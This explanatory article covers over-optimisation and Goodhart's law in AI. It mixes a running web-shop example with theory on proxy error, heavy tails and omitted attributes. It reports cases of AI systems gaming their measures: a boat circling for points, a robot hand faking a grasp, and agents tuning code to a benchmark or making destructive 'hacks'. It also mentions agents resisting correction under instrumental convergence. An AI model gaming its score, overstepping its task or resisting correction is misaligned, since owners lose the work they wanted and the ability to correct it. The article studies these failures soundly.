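# Over-optimisation in capable AI systems: why a system may correct a flaw too hard

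## Targets, measures and optimisation

Over-optimisation is the pursuit of a measure past the point where further gains on it make things worse for whoever set it as a target. Central bankers and school inspectors encountered the problem long before capable AI systems existed. It has become a topic in AI safety because developers train many modern systems to increase a numerical score, and people now also give those systems tasks whose success they check with a score. A system that is very good at increasing a score can do a lot of damage to things the score doesn't measure.

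### A slow web page

The owner of a small online shop has a page that takes six seconds to load. She asks an agent to speed it up, and she judges its work by load time. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as editing files or running programs. The owner also cares that the page is secure, that its prices are accurate and that people can read the code behind it, but she mentions none of this because it seems obvious to her.

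The *true goal* is everything the owner wants from the job, including what she left unsaid. Load time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity she uses in place of the true goal. It is a sensible choice because customers dislike waiting and nobody can directly measure how good a page is. A *flaw* is a difference between how something is and how it should be according to the system's target. If the target is a load time of 2.5 seconds, the six-second page has a flaw of 3.5 seconds. An unprotected payment form is not a flaw in this sense, even though it would alarm the owner, because the target does not cover it.

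Even "load time" can be measured in different ways. Lighthouse, Google's free tool for auditing web pages, reports several timings. One, Largest Contentful Paint, marks when the main content has probably appeared, and Smashing Magazine's *How To Hack Your Google Lighthouse Scores In 2024* (2024) gives anything under 2.5 seconds as a good result. So the owner's number is an estimate of when the page becomes useful, and usefulness is only part of what she wants. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, a web developer showed how loosely such scores can track a site's quality and warned colleagues not to rely on automatic tests without thinking.

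The agent can save time in many ways. It can compress some oversized photographs, losing detail that nobody will miss. It can also delete the script that checks what customers type into the payment form, or show yesterday's prices instead of looking up today's. If each edit saves 200 milliseconds, all three improve the measured time equally.

Peters, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Automated DOM-Level Resolution*, tested a task close to this one. They gave nine language models the underlying structure of 15 popular homepages, along with Lighthouse's list of problems, and asked for repairs. Stronger models such as GPT-4.1 cut the number of reported problems by a little under half in areas like initial loading and responsiveness. Some models also made the pages less visually stable, so that content jumped about more as it loaded. This looks more like a lack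 of skill than over-optimisation, because the models dated from early 2025, worked in a single pass without measuring their own edits, and had visual stability on their list of things to fix. The results do confirm that an edit meant to speed up a page can make it worse in other ways.

A more careful owner could build some of those qualities into the number. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, uses the score

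$$r = C \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

where *B* is the original running time, *T* is the new one, and *C* is 1 if the program passes its correctness checks and 0 if it fails. A correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5. A correct program that is no faster earns nothing, and neither does an incorrect one at any speed. For the shop, a factor like *C* could bring accurate prices into the measure, at least as far as the checks reach. Security would need checks of its own, and readable code is hard to reduce to a 0 or a 1.

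### Three ways of applying pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy. If the owner accepts the first page the agent produces, she applies hardly any. She can apply more in several ways, which differ in what they change.

The simplest method is to take the best of *n* attempts. The agent produces *n* versions of the page independently, and the owner times them all and keeps the fastest. The agent doesn't learn from the results. On average, the fastest version falls at the *n*/(*n* + 1) quantile of what the agent tends to produce, which is the 90th percentile for nine attempts and the 99th for 99. Going higher takes many more attempts, about a thousand for the 99.9th percentile.

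Choosing the fastest-loading page from many attempts can make a rare kind of page common, though it cannot yield a page that the agent would never have written. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of dropping the check on the payment form, and pages without the check always load fastest. The owner then gets an unchecked form 1% of the time from a single attempt, but 63% of the time from the fastest of a hundred, because that is the chance that at least one of the hundred lacks the check.

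In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system's internal parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This repeats over many rounds. Because each round starts from the system the last one produced, behaviour that was very rare at first can become routine. Researchers often track this change with the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a trained model's behaviour has moved from that of its starting model. To compute it, they take outputs from the trained model, find the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the trained model than under the starting model, and average the results. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it rises as the trained model comes to favour outputs that the starting model would seldom have given.

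An agent can also apply pressure without changing its parameters, by revising its own work in a loop. An engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify describes a loop he set up to shorten the build time of Polaris, a library of interface components, which was 19.1 seconds when he began. The agent's instructions included the line "NEVER STOP LOOPING". In every round it wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and measured the result. It kept changes that made the build faster than the baseline and discarded those that made it slower or crashed it.

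The loop made the build 65% faster. It found real waste, including a step that processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it, whereas an earlier request to fix the problem in one go had produced code that would not build at all. The loop also produced what the engineer calls "ugly hacks", such as removing a lot of files. These made the build faster too, so they met the rule for keeping changes, and the engineer discarded them by hand.

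Much of this method's strength comes from accumulating small gains. A hundred successive savings of 1% cut a running time by almost two thirds, though no single one would have been worth an engineer's afternoon. Small losses accumulate in the same way. If each edit makes the code slightly harder to read, the code can become very hard to read even though no single edit seemed bad enough to reject.

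Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran a similar loop on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine. Around 120 automated experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmarks, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Willison credits the project's 974 unit tests, small automatic checks that existing behaviour still works, and adds that a benchmark script turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can act on. Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

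### Scores learned from human judgement

Speed at least comes with a clock. Nothing comparable exists for a helpful answer or a clear explanation, and so developers train a second model to supply the number. People look at pairs of outputs and mark which of the two they prefer. The *reward model* learns to give every output a score *r*, commonly by way of the assumption that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is

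$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The model can then score far more outputs than people could read, and its scores are used as the reward in reinforcement learning or to select the highest-scoring of *n* attempts.

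The method is appealing because, as *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out, judging a result is often easier than specifying it in advance. The paper also gives two reasons why the score remains a proxy. First, the human judgements can be wrong. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback to grasp a ball learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to hold it. Second, a reward model can generalise badly to outputs unlike those it was trained on. Further feedback can correct such errors, provided that somebody notices them. If the shop owner trained a reward model on people's reactions to screenshots of web pages, it might learn to judge layout fairly well, but it would not learn to detect a missing security check, because screenshots don't show one.

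### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on lending, because if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could keep it in check. The limits ended in 1971. Over the next two years bank lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the estimate implied, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its publication.

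Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime, which left banks free to compete for deposits. They bid interest rates on deposits so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. A narrower measure of money continued to behave as predicted. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart was struck that the worst failure was almost always in the relationship for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

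Goodhart put the observation in a joking footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He later reprinted the paper as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, and found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on a minor footnote. In the version people usually quote, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His own 1997 version is blunter and omits "tend to".

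The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the name "Goodhart's law" from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. One of her examples is the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

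Strathern's version is easy to apply in other fields because it mentions neither governments nor statistics, but taken literally it is too strong. Load time does not become worthless when the owner makes it a target, and the first seconds that the agent saves by compressing photographs are probably worth as much as they seem. Neither Strathern's wording nor Goodhart's explains why a measure fails. In Goodhart's case the measure failed because banks and borrowers responded to a new regime, while on the shop's page only the agent is responding.

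### The boat that circled for points

An early case from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, has become the standard illustration in AI. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. Researchers used the game to test reinforcement learning and assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that their trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

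Here the true goal was to finish the race, ideally ahead of the others, the proxy was the game's score, and reinforcement learning supplied the optimisation pressure. The score works fairly well as a proxy for human players because they sit down to a racing game already intending to race. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as the kind of reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn, which in this case changed the best strategy. OpenAI adds that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. The post describes only the result of training, so it does not establish whether the boat's racing improved for a while before a higher score stopped meaning better racing.

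The lagoon case is easy to judge because anyone watching the boat can see that it is not racing. Software agents produce cases that are harder to judge. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up slow programs and then inspected the most extreme results. One agent had studied how the benchmark ran its program and rewritten the code to suit, which made the program extremely fast in the test but no faster in general. Yet tuning a program to the work it will really do is good engineering, and Cui and colleagues concede that the line between such tuning and exploiting the benchmark has to be drawn case by case.

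The shop owner could run into both of these problems and a third. Her agent might engage in *reward hacking* and get a fast reading without shortening her customers' wait. It might show *overeagerness* and, while trying to help, rebuild a checkout that she never asked it to touch. Or it might do just what she asked, but keep cutting tenths of a second until the page is very fast and no longer the page she wanted. If she had been watching, she would have told it to stop before then. When does removing a flaw, or raising a score, stop serving the person who asked?

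## How choosing the highest score also selects for error

The shop owner should want her agent to stop when making the page any faster would do her more harm than good. To define that point, let *V* be the true goal and *U* the proxy. Let *t* be the optimisation pressure, for instance the number of versions of the page from which she keeps the fastest, and let *g*(*t*) be the average true value of the page she keeps. In over-optimisation, *g* first rises with *U*, peaks at some pressure *t*\*, and then falls while *U* keeps rising. Any pressure beyond *t*\* is over-optimisation, even if the page is still better than the original.

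*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a broader definition, under which over-optimisation begins once further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". The difference matters because the owner should carry on if the true goal is still rising, but more slowly than the proxy. If it has levelled off, she is wasting effort, and if it has passed its peak, she should go back to an earlier version.

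### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. *Regressional* effects arise whenever the proxy contains error. Load times vary with how busy the server is, so the version with the best reading out of many was probably both fast and tested when the server was quiet. The owner gets a good page, though a slower one than its reading suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic kind, and unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.

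*Extremal* effects come from pushing a proxy outside the range where anyone has seen it work. Among pages that load in three to eight seconds, the faster ones may well be better, since slow pages tend to carry clutter, but a page that loads in a twentieth of a second is probably blank. This kind of error can occur when someone fits a simple rule to a narrow range, where the terms it omits are too small to notice, and then applies it where those terms dominate. The relationship between the proxy and the goal may also change at some boundary, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes its readings too low.

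Suppose the owner notices that fast-loading shops rarely suffer break-ins. This is probably because careful developers produce both speed and security. If she hires a careful developer, she may get both, but having an agent cut the load time directly makes her shop faster without making it more secure. This is a *causal* effect, in which intervening on the proxy breaks the connection that made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model can learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

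An *adversarial* effect requires another agent with its own aims. Suppose the page carries a script from an advertising firm, and the firm knows that the owner removes anything that slows the measured load time. The firm makes its script wait until the timer stops, so the page freezes just as a customer reaches for a button. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover such effects in its experiments, because the models of the time were not capable enough for adversarial strategies. The paper advises caution in applying its results to models that are capable enough.

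Selection alone can produce the first two kinds, as when the owner keeps the best of *n* pages. Causal effects occur only when someone changes something, as an agent does when it edits code in a loop. The kinds often occur together. Goodhart's monetary example was causal on the authorities' side and partly adversarial on the banks'.

### How much of a winning score is error

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Let *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error, and let *V* and *X* be independent and normal with averages of zero. Now look for a number *k* that makes the remainder *V* − *kU* uncorrelated with *U*:

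$$\mathrm{Cov}(V - kU,\ U) = \mathrm{Var}(V) - k\,[\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)] = 0$$

For variables that are jointly normal, zero correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. The expected true value of an option with score *u* is therefore *ku*:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 versions of the page, and both *V* and *X* have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the highest of them averages about 4.6. The fraction in the formula is one half, so about 2.3 of the winning score is true value and the other 2.3 is error. The same calculation for other numbers of versions gives these averages:

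| Versions of the page | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The error in the winning score grows from row to row, but so does the true value. Because the true value never peaks and then falls, this is not over-optimisation in the strict sense. If the owner can see only the scores, choosing the highest is still her best policy.

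She will still be disappointed if she expects a page worth 4.6. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that this happens to decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimate, when the estimates are unbiased but uncertain. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though less than the 2006 paper indicated. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixed a faulty simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best of three options 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 first published.

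Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this effect when the score is a proxy, *U*, for human values, *V*. A system that searches hard for high values of *U* will tend to find places where *U* exceeds *V*, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It will find most of them where *U* is least reliable.

Suppose the agent is choosing among ten possible edits to the shop's page. Five truly save 100 milliseconds each, and the agent's timings of them have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The other five truly add 200 milliseconds each, but they affect a part of the page with erratic timing, so the standard deviation is 1,000 milliseconds. Every timing is right on average, but when the agent picks the edit with the best timing, it picks a harmful one about nine times in ten. Its choice adds about 170 milliseconds on average, whereas an edit picked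 at random would add only 50.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any measurement. Suppose the owner knows from experience that edits change the load time by around 150 milliseconds in either direction. By the formula above, a measured saving of 120 milliseconds shrinks to 118 if the timing is reliable, while a measured saving of one second shrinks to 22 milliseconds if the timing is erratic, so the owner now chooses the reliable edit. In the example of the thousand pages, every score is equally uncertain, and the correction halves them all. The owner still picks the same page but has a more realistic estimate of how well it will perform.

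Such corrections can be useful even when they are imperfect. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that theirs reduced this kind of bias in evaluations at Meta, and that it outperformed existing methods even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. (The winner's curse is the auction version, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize.)

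*Embedded Agency* therefore treats regressional effects as the easiest to beat and recommends Bayes' rule. The AI researcher Abram Demski had made the same claim but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* The correction depends on having a good prior and a good estimate of the error, and several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked how to get them. The *AISC team report*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the best options usually lie outside the regions where designers have data, so an agent has to rely on its prior where nobody has checked it. A wide enough search will also select for mistakes in the prior. Even if the owner corrects her timings perfectly for noise, they will not show her that the payment form has lost its check.

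### When errors have heavy tails

The steady rise in the table depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and a *light tail* otherwise. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its average has a less than 1% chance of being at least five above. If instead the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5.

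*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that the shape of the tails affects how a high score comes about. Suppose a page scores 10, the sum of its true value *V* and its error *X*. If *V* and *X* are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10. A high score is then good evidence of at least some real quality. If both have densities that fall like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the split of 0 and 10 is more likely than the even one, by a factor of almost four. One component then tends to supply nearly the whole score, and if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, that component is almost always the error.

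*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of both results for selection that keeps every option above a threshold, assuming that error and goal are independent. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, and outweighs the goal's tail by more than a linear factor, the expected true value returns to that of an option picked at random. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than not optimising at all. Because the true value rises before it falls, heavy-tailed error produces over-optimisation in the strict sense.

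El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace the same rise and fall for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with a power-law tail, one that shrinks like a fixed power of 1/*x*. With an exponential error, on the border between light and heavy, the goal levels off and stays level. They also offer a rough warning about selectiveness. If proxy and goal have a correlation of *ρ*, it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than

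$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping roughly the top half, and at 0.99, the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the warning applies to heavy-tailed errors. The errors among the thousand pages are normal, so taking the highest score is still the right policy even though the correlation is only 0.71.

Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. When developers train a model against a reward model, they often penalise its KL divergence from the starting model to keep the two close. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by giving a tiny probability to outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the starting model's rewards exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³. If the trained model produces outputs scoring above a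 million with probability one in 100,000, its average reward rises by more than 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

To investigate whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, though the model's scores for random strings were harder to interpret. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and even 16,000 samples give little information about the far tail. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, over-optimisation should not occur, yet experiments with trained models have found it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent. Training also differs from filtering, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges, because it is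 biased towards finding some high-scoring behaviours over others.

### How the goal can fall below its starting level

If a page's error is independent of its true value, the owner cannot do worse on average by selecting for a high score than by picking at random. A page with a higher true value needs less luck to clear any given threshold, so the pages that clear it are on average at least as good as the whole set. This holds however heavy the tails of the error distribution are.

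For the goal to end up below its starting level, the error has to depend on the goal, so that worse options have a better chance of a very high score. This was true of the ten edits, because the harmful ones had the erratic timings. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* reports a simulation with the same kind of uneven error, in which drawing more samples lowered the winner's average true value until it was worse than a random pick.

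El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true goal. The proxy would therefore pass a check of its average accuracy on both good and bad options. Only the tails of the error distribution differ, and they are thicker for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls without limit.

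This can happen even without heavy tails. Suppose true values are normal around zero, and scores are exact except for pages with a true value between −2 and −1, whose scores have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from those poor pages. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of a page scoring above it approaches −1, even though the score is unbiased for every page. Kwa and colleagues use a similar example to show why an unbiased proxy is not enough for their light-tail result.

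Nor is every kind of dependence harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal. If the goal has variance *a*, the error variance *b*, and the two have covariance *c*, the expected goal at high scores is the score multiplied by

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

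With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 0, this gives the one half from the thousand-page example. The relationship is a straight line, so a proxy that helps at first keeps helping. The correlation between proxy and goal among the top options still shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign".

In their second case, the goal has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, while the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the goal is low. Stricter selection drives the expected goal towards 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal by a factor of 100 in one setting and by a factor of 1,000 in another with a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases like this, where the goal falls to its minimum, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang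 had used it whenever the proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

A harmful kind of dependence can arise without anyone designing it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a true value of only 986, while the highest true value of any setting is 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they do not present it as strong evidence about real recommendation systems.

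### From the theorems to a limit on optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use such results to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise. Some steps of their argument are much stronger than others.

The argument starts from the claim that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall into three errors: the model cannot represent the ideal solution, the training data are a finite sample, and the training process does not find the best fit to that sample. By definition, the total shortfall cannot be negative. They also state that each error is non-negative, but the third can be negative. A model that stops training early can do better on new data than one that fits its sample as closely as possible, which is a common reason for stopping early.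 This mistake matters little, since hardly anyone thinks trained models are perfect, but imperfection alone does not show that a model is over-optimised.

Maier and colleagues next claim that no formal objective captures everything people want. This is plausible, though it rests on argument and experience rather than proof. They add that even a single person rarely has coherent preferences to capture. That is in tension with the rest of their case, because the theorems they rely on require a definite true goal with its own distribution.

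They then turn to the tail results, and acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions. They still call the regime in which optimisation does harm a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, arguing that avoiding it requires an error with a thinner tail than the goal's, and that an error free to grow along many dimensions is unlikely to have one. This is the weakest step in their argument. An exponential error has a thicker tail than a goal confined between 0 and 1, yet El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that with this combination the goal levels off without falling. Nobody knows what tail the error has in a general-purpose system, and this gives us no reason to think that the tail is heavy, or that the worst outcomes have the errors that raise their scores the most.

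Maier and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that developers cannot locate the peak in advance. The shop owner can still check her page after every round and notice when it gets worse, so she would find the peak slightly late. Finding it late does not help if the harm is irreversible, and here the argument also relies on *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If it holds, a strongly optimised agent with the wrong goal would resist correction, and people could lose control of it. Maier and colleagues say their conclusion depends on this hypothesis, and they cite critics who dispute it.

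The theorems do support a more modest caution. A good correlation at ordinary scores is weak evidence about extreme ones, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang also stress, so a developer who cannot check extreme outputs has a reason to stop optimising before reaching them. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent, but give no way to calculate how early to stop or how much to restrict.

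### Errors that favour the goal

An objection that goes by the name of "reverse Goodhart" is that a proxy can just as well err in the goal's favour. Take any pair in which *U* overstates *V* at high scores, and define a second goal:

$$V' = 2U - V$$

Wherever *U* exceeds *V* by some amount, *V′* exceeds *U* by the same amount. The winner among the thousand pages scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3 under *V* and 6.9 under *V′*, so an owner who wanted *V′* would get a page worth more than its score.

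Some cases are more natural than *V′*. The owner might judge her page by its load time on the oldest phone that any customer uses. Edits that help that phone may also help all the others, and the total benefit may then grow faster than the improvement she measures.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for a jointly normal goal and error, the goal rises faster than the proxy only if the multiplier is greater than 1, which requires a covariance *c* below −*b*. The error must therefore run quite strongly against the goal, so that the proxy understates good options and overstates bad ones. A score with a correct Bayesian adjustment has a multiplier of exactly 1, so the proxy must be even more conservative than a correctly adjusted score.

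The objection is mathematically sound. It shows that optimising an imperfect proxy need not end badly, so anyone who expects harm needs an argument about human goals and the proxies people choose for them. Ordinary measurement noise doesn't support the objection, because it is usually unrelated to the goal and so inflates the winning score. Errors of omission rarely support it either. The owner left the payment check and the correct prices out of her target, but she wanted to keep both.

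## What happens to considerations the target leaves out

Better measurement reduces the error that comes from choosing the highest score, but it doesn't protect what the target omits. Even if the owner measures the page's speed exactly, an agent can damage the page's security, because security uses resources that the agent could use to make the page faster.

### Ten hours of work

Suppose the owner has ten hours of work to divide between speed and security. If *s* hours go to speed and *r* to security, the page is worth

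$$V = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{r}, \qquad s + r = 10$$

The square roots mean that each further hour helps less than the one before. Her measure, *U* = √*s*, is exactly the value the page gets from its speed, with no noise.

| Hours on speed | Hours on security | Measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Increasing the time spent on speed from one hour to five raises both the measure and the true value. Going from five hours to ten raises the measure by 41% but lowers the true value by 29%, so the page is worth less than it was with one hour of speed work. Nearly two thirds of that fall comes from the tenth hour, which adds 0.16 to the measure but takes away security's last hour, which was worth 1.

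An owner who tested this target between one hour and five would find nothing wrong with it, because over that range a faster page is always better. The measure then keeps rising smoothly past the point where the page is best.

### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask under what conditions this has to happen. They describe the world as a list of numerical attributes, and a person's utility rises strictly with each one. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so once the limit is reached, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

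The person then gives a robot a target that strictly increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the resource limit, and eventually maximises the target, which is its only connection to what the person wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how the robot searches, so the outcome doesn't depend on how good its search method is.

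Their basic result is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the robot has settled on a state in which security is still above its minimum. Lowering security slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the robot could use to increase speed and reach a higher-scoring state, so it had not settled after all. This can happen even if the robot is not hostile to security and has no representation of it.

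This may not be a bad outcome, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If the page were worth 2*s* + *r*, an hour on speed would always be worth two on security, and the owner herself would spend all ten hours on speed. To guarantee harm, they need a further condition, which is that for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level or better is bounded. If this holds, pushing any incomplete target to its limit lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If the set is unbounded for some level, the robot can push at least one incomplete target to its limit while utility keeps returning to that level or better.

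Roughly, the condition is that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. This is often because returns diminish, or because each further gain sacrifices more of the other attributes.

In the ten-hour example, the contribution from security can't fall below zero, so the loss can't exceed 29%. Suppose instead that the page is worth ln *s* + ln *r* and the measure is ln *s*. An even split gives a true value of 3.2. The true value falls to −1.8 with one minute left for security and to −5.9 with one second, while the measure can never exceed 2.3. A real payment form probably lies between these two cases. The shop could lose far more from stolen card details than it will ever earn from a faster page, but the loss would be finite.

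Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. When the target includes only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens for every other pair. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, fully optimising any pair leaves a total of 14.1, which is 29% lower. The loss is the same as in the ten-hour example because that example is the same problem with two attributes instead of four. The recommender example is purely arithmetical, and no one fitted it to a real platform.

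The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the idea informally some years earlier. In *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), he considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is harmful if people care about one of them. He compares this to King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat.

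The qualifier "often" is needed because an agent has no reason to push a variable that doesn't affect its objective. The theorem gets from "often" to "always" only by assuming that every attribute draws on the shared resource. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises another doubt. A system told to make as many widgets as possible gains from controlling more of the world, but one told to make 15 might simply make 15. The theorem excludes that case because under its targets a little more is always better. As the post's title suggests, though, a system trying to make the count of 15 as certain as possible could also gain from more control.

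### Whether speed and security must compete

The assumption of a resource limit is the most open to question, because many real pages are far from any limit. The agent can compress the shop's oversized photographs without weakening security, and deleting an abandoned advertising script may make the page both faster and safer. As long as such edits remain available, optimising for a target that omits security does not harm security and may improve it.

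A page could also be as fast as possible and as secure as possible at once. The theorem does not apply to such a page, because making it less secure would not make it faster. An agent optimising for speed would then have no reason to remove the payment check, but it would have no reason to keep the check either, so it would not correct an accidental deletion.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes a system's behaviour in a simple simulated world by how often it takes each action in each situation. All the achievable behaviours, plotted this way, form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a system that starts inside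 the solid and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both. When it reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward.

They then tested how often this happens. In small worlds such as grids and branching trees, they drew true rewards at random and made proxies by blending each with a second random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as they optimised the proxy harder. That percentage depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, and blending in a random reward differs from leaving a consideration out of the target.

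In the ten-hour example, speed and security compete for labour. Cheap AI labour could largely remove that competition, since an owner who can afford a thousand hours may get both. But speed and security also compete over running time, because the payment check runs whenever a customer pays. If the check adds 200 milliseconds, no amount of extra labour can make it instant, and an agent with unlimited hours has more opportunity to find the check and remove it. This second kind of competition is most likely to remain after an agent has made all the easy improvements, which is also when over-optimisation becomes a danger.

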